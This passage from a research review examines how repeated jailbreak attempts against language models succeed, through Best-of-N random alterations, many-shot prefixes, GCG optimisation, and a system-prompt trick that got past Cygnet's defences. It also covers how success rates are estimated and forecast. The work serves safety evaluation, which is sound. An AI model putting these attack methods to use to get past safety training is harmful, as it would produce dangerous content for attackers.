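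By comparison, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. More than half of the eventual successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts, compared with only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a 100-attempt run on GPT-4o at about $9, including the judge. They also fitted a power law to the curves of success against number of attempts, which raises separate questions about measurement.

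Image attacks had a lower success rate than text attacks on every model that the team tested with both. After 7,200 attempts, the success rate on GPT-4o was 56% with images and 87% with text. Among the Claude and GPT models, image attacks had the lowest success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%, compared with 88% on Claude 3 Opus. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, audio attacks had a higher success rate than text or image attacks, at 59%. The success rate on GPT-4o's speech interface was about 71%.

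These models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence about current services. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Hughes and colleagues kept the main figures and expanded the list of systems the attack could break to include o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In an online comment, Hughes reported a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts for the smaller o1-mini, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. He had checked the successes by hand, but only quickly. If the figure holds, training the model to reason helped somewhat, but most requests still got through.

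### Random answers or varied requests

In Best-of-N, a program alters the request at random and the model samples its answer at random. Hughes and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by removing one source of randomness at a time.

The researchers first sent the unaltered text 500 times at temperature 1. Altered requests succeeded much more often on all the models, but the preprint is inconsistent about how much more. Its cost table gives success rates after 500 altered attempts of 66% for GPT-4o, 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The discussion of the experiment gives almost the same numbers, but apparently swaps GPT-4o and Claude, and reports gains of 3.5 to 22 times over unaltered requests. If the swapped names are the only error, 500 unaltered attempts succeeded on about 19% of requests for GPT-4o, 7% for Gemini and 2.5% for Claude. Sending Claude 3.5 Sonnet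 a plain picture of the request 500 times produced no harmful answers.

The team then kept the alterations but set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness in the answers. The success rate on text after 10,000 attempts fell by 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. When the team also dropped the alterations and repeated the same text at temperature 0, 500 attempts did hardly better than one on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

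For these commercial models, varying the request mattered more than drawing a new answer to the same request. Some open models produce harmful answers much more readily under plain repetition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. They got harmful answers to 52% of the requests by repeating them unchanged, 69% by paraphrasing them and 89% by making the same kinds of character changes that Hughes and colleagues used. Random variation in the answers was therefore enough to reach more than half the full method's success rate. Paraphrasing helped less than character changes, though both supplied new text for every attempt, so the kind of variation seems to matter too.

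In an early version of Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, one attack used a fixed prompt and ran the model at temperature 0, so the 100 attempts were in effect one attempt counted 100 times. Each stored answer was genuine, and nothing in the text revealed the problem. They now recommend counting the distinct answers to each request before trusting a success rate over many attempts.

Hughes and colleagues took the altered requests that had succeeded and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, these prompts succeeded again 46.0% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24.3% on GPT-4o and 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average over six models was 29%, and it rose only to 33% at temperature 0. (These averages come from the preprint's per-model figures; its summary statements give several different values.) At temperature 0, individual prompts tended to succeed either almost every time or almost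 never.

A prompt that has worked once is unreliable on a retry, but it is still much more likely to work than a typical altered version of the same request. If every version had the same chance, a prompt that had worked once would do no better on a retry than any other, and for a request that took thousands of attempts, that chance would usually be well below 1%. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, a successful prompt worked again about one time in seven, although more than 70% of the successes took over 100 attempts. The comparison is rough because easy requests raise the averages above.

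Some simple mathematics shows why this favours varied requests. Let $p(z)$ be the success probability of one attempt with altered version $z$, and $\bar p$ its average over all the versions that the program might draw. An attacker who draws a new version every time succeeds at least once in $N$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-\bar p)^N.$$

An attacker who draws one version and repeats it $N$ times succeeds with an average probability of

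$$\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[1-(1-p(z))^N\right],$$

which is never larger than the first expression. The two are equal when all versions have the same chance (or when $N$ is 1), and they can be far apart when a few versions work well and most don't work at all.

In an invented example, one version of a request in 100 produces a harmful answer 30% of the time and the others never do, so the average success rate is 0.3%. An attacker who tries 500 different versions has about a 78% chance of at least one success. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen version 500 times has about a 1% chance, because that version probably never works. Varying the request can therefore help the attacker greatly without raising the average success rate. It may also raise that rate, for example if odd spelling makes a request look less like the ones in the safety-training data.

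The calculation also explains why Best-of-N still works at temperature 0. Each version of the request then gets nearly the same answer every time, but the program can keep drawing new versions until one gets a harmful answer.

The connection to shallow alignment is less certain. As with long prompts, researchers can't tell from a count of harmful answers whether an alteration affects the opening of the answer or what follows it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that alterations widen the range of answers the model might give, which would fit either explanation.

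### Which requests hold out

An attacker who knew which alterations defeat the safety training could skip most of the attempts. Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns but found no significant relationship between the alterations that worked and the content of the request. When they showed models a list of successful altered prompts and a list of failed ones, the models' descriptions of the two lists did not differ in any useful way.

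The relative difficulty of the requests was more predictable. The team ranked the requests by how many attempts each needed and compared the rankings across models. The rank correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. Two repeat runs on GPT-4o mini with different seeds gave 0.78 and 0.86, so some pairs of different models agreed about as well as two runs on one model.

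The number of attempts needed for any one request was far less stable and often varied by several powers of ten between runs. A request that takes many attempts on one model is thus likely to take relatively many on another, but a developer can't tell from this whether it will take 100 or 10,000. The correlations could reflect similar training data at different companies, or some requests may have fewer possible answers that a judge would count as harmful. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these causes.

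### Models with extra defences

Hughes and colleagues also attacked two systems with stronger protection than ordinary refusal training. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Best-of-N succeeded on 52% of requests after 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% for a Llama model of the same size without this defence. The defence also changed which requests were hard, and their order of difficulty correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the order on other models.

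The other system was Cygnet, a commercial model from the company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with further defences the company has not disclosed. The standard attack, with up to 6,000 attempts, succeeded on only 5% of requests. The researchers then wrote a system prompt that changed the format of Cygnet's answers, in the hope of getting them past any filters, and the rate rose to 67%. (One caption in the preprint gives 86%, but the text has 67% throughout.)

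The 67% figure applies only to an attacker who can write the system prompt. In 90% of the answers that the judge flagged, Cygnet had broken off with a notice that the defence had cut in. Hughes and colleagues still counted these answers as successful attacks because harmful information had appeared before the notice. The rate would probably have been lower if the judge had required a complete answer.

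### Adding example dialogues

Repetition can also make many-shot jailbreaking more effective. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues built a prefix of 100 example dialogues in which an assistant complies with requests that were not in the test set. On its own, with one attempt per request, the prefix succeeded on 6.3% of the test requests.

They then put the prefix in front of each request and ran Best-of-N on the whole prompt. After 6,000 attempts, the success rate was 89.2%, against 74.2% without the prefix. The combined attack also reached 74% with less than a twentieth of the 6,000 attempts needed without the prefix. The preprint gives the number as 274 in its text and 218 in its detailed table. Only 218 matches the 28-fold saving that the preprint reports, so 274 may be left over from an earlier calculation.

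Part of the gain may come from variety within the prefix. Between attempts, the program altered the text of both the prefix and the request, and changed the order of the examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a fixed prefix would work with repeated sampling alone.

For the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers used a different kind of prefix, which another language model had written and revised until it worked on several requests at once. The reduction in attempts was even larger on GPT-4o, where 149 attempts with the prefix did as well as 6,000 without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro remained the hardest target, although the attack's success rate rose from 44.7% to 56.6%. A limit of a few hundred attempts might look safe to a developer who tests only requests without a prefix, but fail once an attacker adds one.

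### Optimising the prompt or drawing more answers

Writing a better prompt costs computing time that an attacker could spend on more attempts. Beyer and colleagues treated this as a budget problem. Suppose an attack runs for $T$ optimisation steps and draws $n_t$ answers with the prompt from step $t$. If a step costs $C_t^{\text{opt}}$ and an answer costs $C_t^{\text{sample}}$, the attacker looks for the most harmful answer while keeping

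$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t^{\text{opt}}+n_t\,C_t^{\text{sample}}\right)\le B,$$

where $B$ is the total budget.

Most earlier attacks are at one end of this range. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known method for open models, runs hundreds of search steps to find a string of tokens to add to the request, then draws a single answer at temperature 0. Best-of-N is at the other end and draws one answer for each new prompt, with no optimisation. Beyer and colleagues tested points between these ends with five existing attacks, including GCG, on four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used the first 100 HarmBench requests, drew answers at temperature 0.7 and measured compute in arithmetic operations.

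Sampling more answers used computation more efficiently than running more optimisation steps. Depending on the attack, one optimisation step took as much computation as generating 35 to 392 answers of 256 tokens each. To match the harm that the original attacks achieved with a single answer, the most efficient mix used 100 to 200 answers and far fewer optimisation steps, and needed up to 100 times less computation. With the same total computation, sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. For higher levels of harm, the best number of answers was close to 500, the most tested, so the true optimum could be higher.

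They also compared ways of spreading the answers over the search. Drawing all of them from the final prompt did nearly as well as sharing them among the prompts from every step. Varying the request had a large benefit in Best-of-N, but successive prompts in an optimisation run can be quite similar, and the search has already moved them towards ones that work. The $p(z)$ in the earlier formula therefore probably varies less between these prompts than between random misspellings, so there is less to gain from switching.

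Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell into three rough groups by harmfulness score: refusals, answers that complied without giving much relevant information, and clearly harmful answers. Optimising prompts with GCG made refusals less common, but the answers that did not refuse were about as harmful as before. In the simple model of repeated attempts from the previous section, GCG thus lowers $r$, the chance of a refusing opening, and leaves $h$, the chance of harm after any other opening, about the same. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, one other attack consistently improved their prompts from step to step. Much of the other attacks' success came from the extra tries at each step.

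Beyer and colleagues tested the role of the opening more directly. Standard GCG searches for a prompt that makes one chosen compliant opening likely. They instead searched for a prompt that makes the first token of the answer as unpredictable as possible. On Llama 3.1 8B, after 250 steps, this version succeeded on 29% of requests with one answer and 84% with 50 answers, compared with 37% and 79% for standard GCG. The new goal did not specify which answers were harmful or compliant, yet its success rate with 50 answers was nearly double the 46% from repeating the plain request 50 times. This supports the idea that many refusals depend on the first token. It also suggests why a higher temperature is a poor substitute, since raising the temperature makes every token more random and soon ruins the answer.

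Both versions also worked against the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues had trained to return to a refusal after a harmful start. Standard GCG succeeded on 4% of requests with one answer and 52% with 50, while the new version went from 1% to 55%. Beyer and colleagues suspect that the training covered too narrow a range of openings. A Llama 3 model with circuit breakers was much more resistant. With 50 answers, standard GCG succeeded on 11% of requests and the new version on 7%. Hughes and colleagues found a far higher rate for circuit breakers, 52%, but they allowed 10,000 attempts and used a different judge.

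Repeated sampling can reverse which of two models looks safer. With standard GCG and one answer per request, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers per request, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama, because Gemma gave harmful answers less often on any one try but gave them to more of the requests.

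## Measuring and predicting success over many attempts

The ranking of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B by attack success rate can reverse between one attempt and 50 because the rate for many attempts depends on more than the average. The rate for one attempt is the average success probability over all requests, while the rate for many attempts also depends on how much that probability varies between requests. A model that complies often with a few requests can have the same average as one that complies rarely with all of them, but an attacker who makes many attempts will succeed on far more requests against the second model.

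### From one request to a whole benchmark

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened in earlier attempts, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. This gives the formula already used above for the chance of at least one success:

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is close to $Np$ while $Np$ is small, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. For small $p$, that chance reaches about 63% when $N=1/p$ and then levels off towards 100%.

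A benchmark has $K$ requests with different probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and its expected success rate is the average of their separate curves:

$$\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

The order of the steps matters here. Averaging the probabilities first and then applying the formula gives a different and usually much higher answer. In an invented benchmark, half the requests have $p=0.01$ and the other half $p=0.0001$:

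| Attempts per request | Easier half | Harder half | ASR@N | ASR@N if every request had the average $p$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 82% | over 99.9% |

For a given average $p$, unequal difficulty lowers ASR@N when $N$ is above 1, because further attempts at an easy request add nothing after the first success. The 1.6% per attempt calculated earlier for Llama-2-7B-Chat assumed that all requests were equally difficult, so if their difficulty varied, the average must have been higher.

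Zhang and colleagues found a real case of this when they tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B. SAGE, which has the model assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. LlamaGuard-3-8B, a separate safety classifier, stopped 95.6%, so SAGE let through about a twentieth as many attempts. With 100 attempts at each request, however, the attacker succeeded on 12 of the 100 requests under SAGE and 10 under the classifier.

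### Estimating the rate from stored attempts

Researchers don't know $p_i$. They have $M$ stored attempts at a request, of which $k$ succeeded. The obvious method is to put $k/M$ in place of $p$, but a better one is to ask how often a random choice of $N$ stored attempts would contain no success. There are $\binom{M}{N}$ ways to choose $N$ attempts, and $\binom{M-k}{N}$ of them avoid every success, so the estimate is

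$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}.$$

With 100 stored attempts, 2 successes and $N=10$, the fraction is $(90\times 89)/(100\times 99)$, or 0.809, and the estimate is 19.1%. Putting 2% into the simpler formula gives 18.3%. The simpler formula is too low on average, because one success fewer than expected lowers the estimate by more than one extra success raises it. The exact formula has no such bias if the attempts are independent. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, trace the exact formula to 2021 work by Chen and colleagues on code-writing models, where the same quantity is called Pass@N.

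The exact formula works only up to $N=M$. The simpler formula gives an estimate for any $N$, but a poor one when $N$ is much larger than $M$. If a request never succeeds in 100 attempts, the simpler formula predicts a zero chance of success for any number of attempts, although the true probability may be higher. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is about a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail, but less than a 1% chance that 1,000 do.

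The same counts also show how many attempts an attack needs. In a random ordering of the stored attempts, the first success comes on average at position $(M+1)/(k+1)$, which is about 34 for 2 successes in 100 attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared two attacks that both broke around nine in ten requests on undefended Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B within 100 attempts. Across those two models and Gemma, the median request took fewer than 2 attempts with one attack and 11 to 25 with the other. These medians exclude requests for which no attempt succeeded.

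### Attempts that are not separate

The exact formula is correct for the stored attempts, however they were generated. It describes an attacker's chances only if each attempt is a new draw, unlike those in Zhang and colleagues' early test with a fixed prompt at temperature 0. If all 100 stored answers to each request are identical, $k$ is either 0 or 100, and the estimate is the same at $N=1$ and $N=100$. Repetition then looks useless to the attacker, even though identical answers don't test it.

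After the researchers repaired the pipeline, the ratio of distinct answers to attempts for the median request was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests. They advise treating a low ratio as a warning, because a classifier that blocks an attempt usually returns the same message every time.

### How a power law can arise

Making 10,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so it would help to predict the end of the curve from its beginning. Hughes and colleagues fitted their Best-of-N results with the formula

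$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between models and between text, images and audio. When most requests have already produced a success, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ is close to $1-\text{ASR@}N$, the share of requests that still hold out. This is a power law, in which ten times as many attempts always divide the quantity on the left by the same number, $10^b$. For $b=0.4$ that number is about 2.5. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and to forecast, one extends the line.

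Schaeffer, Kazdan, Hughes and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the straight line is surprising, because the corresponding quantity for a single request is about $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially. With $p=0.01$, going from 1,000 to 2,000 attempts divides the chance of continued failure by about 23,000, whereas a power law with $b=0.4$ divides it by only 1.3. In the Best-of-N data for 159 HarmBench requests, they found that individual requests followed exponential curves, while the average over requests followed a power law for most models. They found the same contrast in small language models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems.

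Each request's chance of holding out falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the share of all requests still holding out can fall more slowly, as a power law, because requests differ in difficulty and the harder ones take longer to produce a success. After $N$ attempts, nearly all requests with a per-attempt success probability $p$ well above $1/N$ have produced a success, and nearly all with $p$ well below $1/N$ have not, so the share still holding out is roughly the share with $p$ below $1/N$. If the share of requests with $p$ below some small value $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^b$, then the share holding out after $N$ attempts is proportional to $N^{-b}$.

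Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version. Suppose the probability density of $p$ over requests behaves like $C\,p^{\,b-1}$ close to zero. Then for large $N$

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\sim C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under mild conditions the converse holds too, so a true power law requires this kind of density near zero. With $b$ below 1 the density rises steeply towards zero, which means many requests that almost never succeed. If difficulty were uniform between zero and some upper limit, $b$ would be 1.

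The result also covers an exception. For Llama 3 8B, the quantity on the left fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that every request produced a success within the budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible ones to slow the average down. (The 94% that Hughes and colleagues reported for this size of Llama came after a check by hand, which may account for the difference.)

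The tail near zero is also the hardest part to measure. After 1,000 attempts, a request with $p=0.0001$ usually looks the same as one with $p=0$. Schaeffer and colleagues address this by choosing a family of distributions and fitting it so that the share of requests with a success probability below one divided by the number of attempts matches the data. On artificial data with a known exponent, this gave about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. On the real jailbreak data, where the true exponent is unknown, they could only check that the two methods roughly agreed.

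### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues turned the same idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}.$$

Near zero only the first factor matters, so $\alpha$ plays the part of the exponent $b$. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives, for large $N$,

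$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The method starts with $n$ attempts at each request, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. It treats a request with no successes as one that could have almost any small probability, which the simple average of $1-(1-k/n)^N$ does not. In the version that worked best in most tests, the measured rate at $n$ attempts then replaces the constant in front of $N^{-\alpha}$. Writing the approximation once for $N$ and once for $n$, and dividing, gives the anchored formula

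$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha=0.4$ and half the requests have succeeded within 100 attempts, the share still refused after 1,000 is $0.5\times 0.1^{0.4}$, or about 20%, so the predicted success rate is about 80%. Reaching 95% would take about 32,000 attempts. With $\alpha=0.8$, it would take only about 1,800. The formulas in Feng and colleagues' paper imply that a small exponent means slow growth, although the paper says the opposite at one point.

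The test of SABER used 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, for twelve combinations in all. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple average. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but this report uses the abstract's figure of 1.66 because it matches the average of the errors listed for the twelve combinations.

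SABER's average error of 1.66 points makes the task look a little easier than it was, because in six of the twelve combinations the true rate at 1,000 attempts was already above 97%, which left little room for error. In the other six, the average error was about 2.5 points, and the worst was 6 points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini. SABER predicted too low a rate in nine of the twelve combinations and too high a rate in two. Fitting it on 40 requests instead of 159 raised its average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

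The fitted numbers depend on the attack, the judge and the list of requests as well as the model. Changing any of these changes $\alpha$, and so how fast the success rate grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, random text changes succeeded less often at first than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack text, but overtook it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, random text changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%, according to the HarmBench judge.

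The standard Beta distribution may also be a poor choice, because it allows success probabilities all the way up to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues got good fits only after adding a parameter for the largest success probability, because on most models no request came anywhere near $p=1$. Anchoring the forecast to a measured rate probably corrects part of the resulting error, but not an error in the tail.

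### An exponential turn, or too few requests

A power law implies that the success rate approaches 100% ever more slowly. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that under some attacks it speeds up. They combined repeated sampling with attack text from two known search methods, GCG and AutoDAN, mostly on open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Without the added text, the results were close to a power law. With it, the curves for several models bent downward, and they fitted them with

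$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

The extra factor applies when even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success per attempt. For large $N$, the share of requests with no success after $N$ attempts must then fall at least as fast as the chance of repeated failure at that minimum. The constant $\mu$ is positive in this case, and zero when some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without an attack, most requests had a probability of a safe answer close to 1. With GCG text, the highest probabilities were around 0.9, so nearly every request would succeed within a few dozen attempts.

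Halder and colleagues derive both regimes from a physics model of disordered magnets, in which the attack text acts like an external magnetic field. A weak field gives a power law, and a strong field gives an exponential. They describe the agreement with real language models as qualitative. The steepest curves also flatten out where the attack still fails on about one request in 1,000, which they attribute to the numerical limits of their code.

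Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the usual reading of the exponential turn. The starting point is a formula for the success probability of one altered version $a$ of a request $b$ at temperature $T$:

$$p_{b,a}=\min\left(1,\;e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}\right).$$

Here $\alpha_b$ is a barrier that belongs to the request and doesn't change with temperature (it is unrelated to SABER's exponent), and $\eta_{b,a}$ is a second barrier that varies randomly with each alteration. Five numbers describe how the two barriers vary over a benchmark. They can also be used to predict what happens when an attacker draws several answers to each altered version, which a single count of attempts can't describe. In the four chat models Biroli tested, drawing more answers to the same version began to bring diminishing returns at between about 2 and 15 answers.

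When each altered version of a request is sampled once, success depends on the average of $p_{b,a}$ over alterations. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of this average is roughly normally distributed across requests, so the average is roughly log-normal. Near zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of $p$. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded therefore does not fall as a fixed power of $N$, and its slope on logarithmic axes steepens roughly in proportion to $\log N$.

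To test this, Biroli ran 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests on two Qwen2.5 chat models and fitted the five numbers to the first 100 versions. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at a few hundred, and did not settle at a constant value. Biroli measured forecasting error on the logarithm (base 10) of the share of requests that had not yet succeeded. The error was 0.09 for both models, which is a factor of about 1.2. A Beta fit like SABER's had errors of 0.22 and 0.29, the larger of which is a factor of about 2. Across three ways of labelling the answers, a plain power law was off by between 0.15 and 1.30, at worst a factor of 20.

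A rising exponent would also explain why SABER's predictions were mostly too low, since a fixed exponent taken from the first 100 attempts would be too small for the next 900. But the practical difference can be slight. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods did equally well up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only after attacks had succeeded on more than 99.9% of requests. At that point, a twofold error in the share of requests still refused is the difference between success rates of 99.90% and 99.95%. That matters for requests where a single success would be a disaster, but much less for ranking models.

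On the exponential turn, the argument starts from the size of the test set. Any real benchmark has a finite number of requests, $P$, and one of them is the hardest. Once $N$ is well above $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is that request's success probability, all the others have fallen and the average is

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx\frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{P}.$$

This is exponential whatever shape the curve would have had with unlimited requests. In the invented benchmark from the start of the section, for example, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls from 68% after 100 attempts to 45% after 1,000. A power law through these two points predicts a success rate of 70% at 10,000 attempts and 80% at 100,000, but the true values are 82% and over 99.9%.

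Biroli tested the explanation by computing the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the predicted curve until its hardest request began to dominate, which happened later in larger subsets. This is strong evidence that test-set size affects the curve in Biroli's data, but it doesn't show whether the same effect explains the results of Halder and colleagues' attacks. Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, and the theory explicitly excludes attacks such as GCG that search step by step. GCG may really raise the success probability of every request of a given kind. Repeating Halder and colleagues' tests with many more requests could distinguish the two explanations, since the turn should move to higher $N$ if it comes from the size of the test set and stay in place if the attack causes it.

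All four groups accept the average of $1-(1-p_i)^N$ over requests as the success rate after $N$ attempts. They disagree about how many requests have a very small $p_i$, which a short test can't measure directly. Any forecast for far more attempts than were made therefore depends on an assumption about the hardest requests.

### Rare failures among many different requests

A company that runs a chat service has a related problem. It receives an enormous number of different requests, most of them only once, and wants to know whether any will produce a dangerous answer. That depends mainly on the requests with the highest probability of producing one.

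Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If $n$ users each send one query, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This can be high even if every $p_i$ is small. To forecast it, the team needs to know how large the largest $p_i$ become as $n$ grows. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out small values. Extreme value theory suggests that, in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it.

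Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by a constant, where $p$ is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. The constant is then two thirds, and extrapolating the line gives about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

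For their main test, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability of one specific harmful answer to each query, which a model can compute in a single pass without sampling. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts improved with larger samples, and 86% were within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000.

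The probability of one exact wording is a poor estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team therefore drew 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term for the substance, though such answers aren't necessarily useful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

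The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, while real services handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and changes approach breaks that assumption, so the method is better suited to estimating risk from ordinary traffic than from a determined opponent. Each forecast also relies on only ten scores, which makes it sensitive to which queries are in the test.

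### Judge errors add up

Every formula so far treats the judge's verdict as correct. Suppose instead that the judge flags a harmless answer by mistake with probability $f$, and recognises a harmful one with probability $s$. The chance that one attempt counts as a success is then

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p),$$

and the measured rate follows $1-(1-q)^N$. The two kinds of error have very different effects. Missed harmful answers only slow the curve down: a judge that recognises half of them makes the attacker appear to need twice as many attempts. False flags push every request towards 100% even if the model never gives a harmful answer. For such a model, the measured success rate would be:

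| False flags per answer, $f$ | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 99% accurate judge is good enough for a test that makes one attempt per request, but useless for a test that makes 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate $f$ is below 0.01%, a judge must assess about 30,000 harmless answers without a false flag, far more than most checks of judges include.

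Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request from Llama 2-7B-Chat, and the measured success rate depended on how the answers were scored. A check for stock refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier 80%, a language-model judge 50%, and one researcher's informal reading about 42%. The phrase check reached 100% because every request had at least one answer without a listed phrase, and some of these answers were incoherent text that repeated words from the request. Even if only 5% of answers lack a listed phrase, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is 99.4%.

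The manual figure is also uncertain, because the reader relied on personal judgement. But it is close to the language-model judge's figure, and both are far above zero. Repeated attempts therefore exposed real failures in this model, although half of the highest estimate is due to the choice of judge.

Biroli measured judge error more formally, with a blind human review of 500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The review upheld only 14% of the flags from one judge, Granite Guardian, and 79% of those from the HarmBench classifier. In the experiments, Granite Guardian had flagged 4.4% of answers and the HarmBench classifier 0.3%, so they probably wrongly flagged nearly 4% and about 0.06% of answers respectively. If those errors were spread evenly over requests, Granite Guardian would report a false success for about 98% of requests within 100 attempts, and the HarmBench classifier for about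 6%. The review also found that about 3% of the answers both judges had passed were harmful, although the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

False flags can also change the shape of the curve. If every answer has at least a probability $f$ of being flagged, no request can have a measured probability much below $f$, and the curve must turn exponential at around $1/f$ attempts. In Biroli's data for the smaller Qwen model, the curve turned exponential at about 100 attempts with labels from Granite Guardian, but had not done so by 10,000 with labels from the HarmBench classifier. Halder and colleagues, who used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the judge, also reported an exponential turn. A lenient judge may partly explain their result, along with the attack and the number of requests.

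A narrower definition of success also lowers the rate. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests against SAGE, 67 of 100 requests produced at least one answer the judge counted as harmful, but only 24 produced one with specific, usable details.

### What makes two success rates comparable

Papers that publish an ASR@N should also give the number of attempts per request and describe what changed between them. "100 attempts" can mean 100 answers to one prompt, 100 altered prompts with one answer each, or several searches that learn from their failures. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and found that the number of attempts allowed to each determined which did better. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with five searches of up to five rounds, while one based on a fictional story succeeded on 32% with a single answer. When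 they cut the rewriting attack to one search of five rounds and gave the story attack five answers, the rates became 16% for rewriting and 66% for the story. Attacks that use the same number of answers can still require different amounts of computation, because some also run other models or many search steps.

The description should also include the temperature and other sampling settings, the system prompt, any prefilled text or example dialogues, and the stopping rule. An experiment that ends at the first flagged answer gives no count of successes $k$, so nobody can apply the exact formula to it. For any attack that uses many attempts, the right baseline is repetition of the unaltered request with the same settings and the same $N$, because a baseline of one attempt would make gains from repetition look like gains from the attack.

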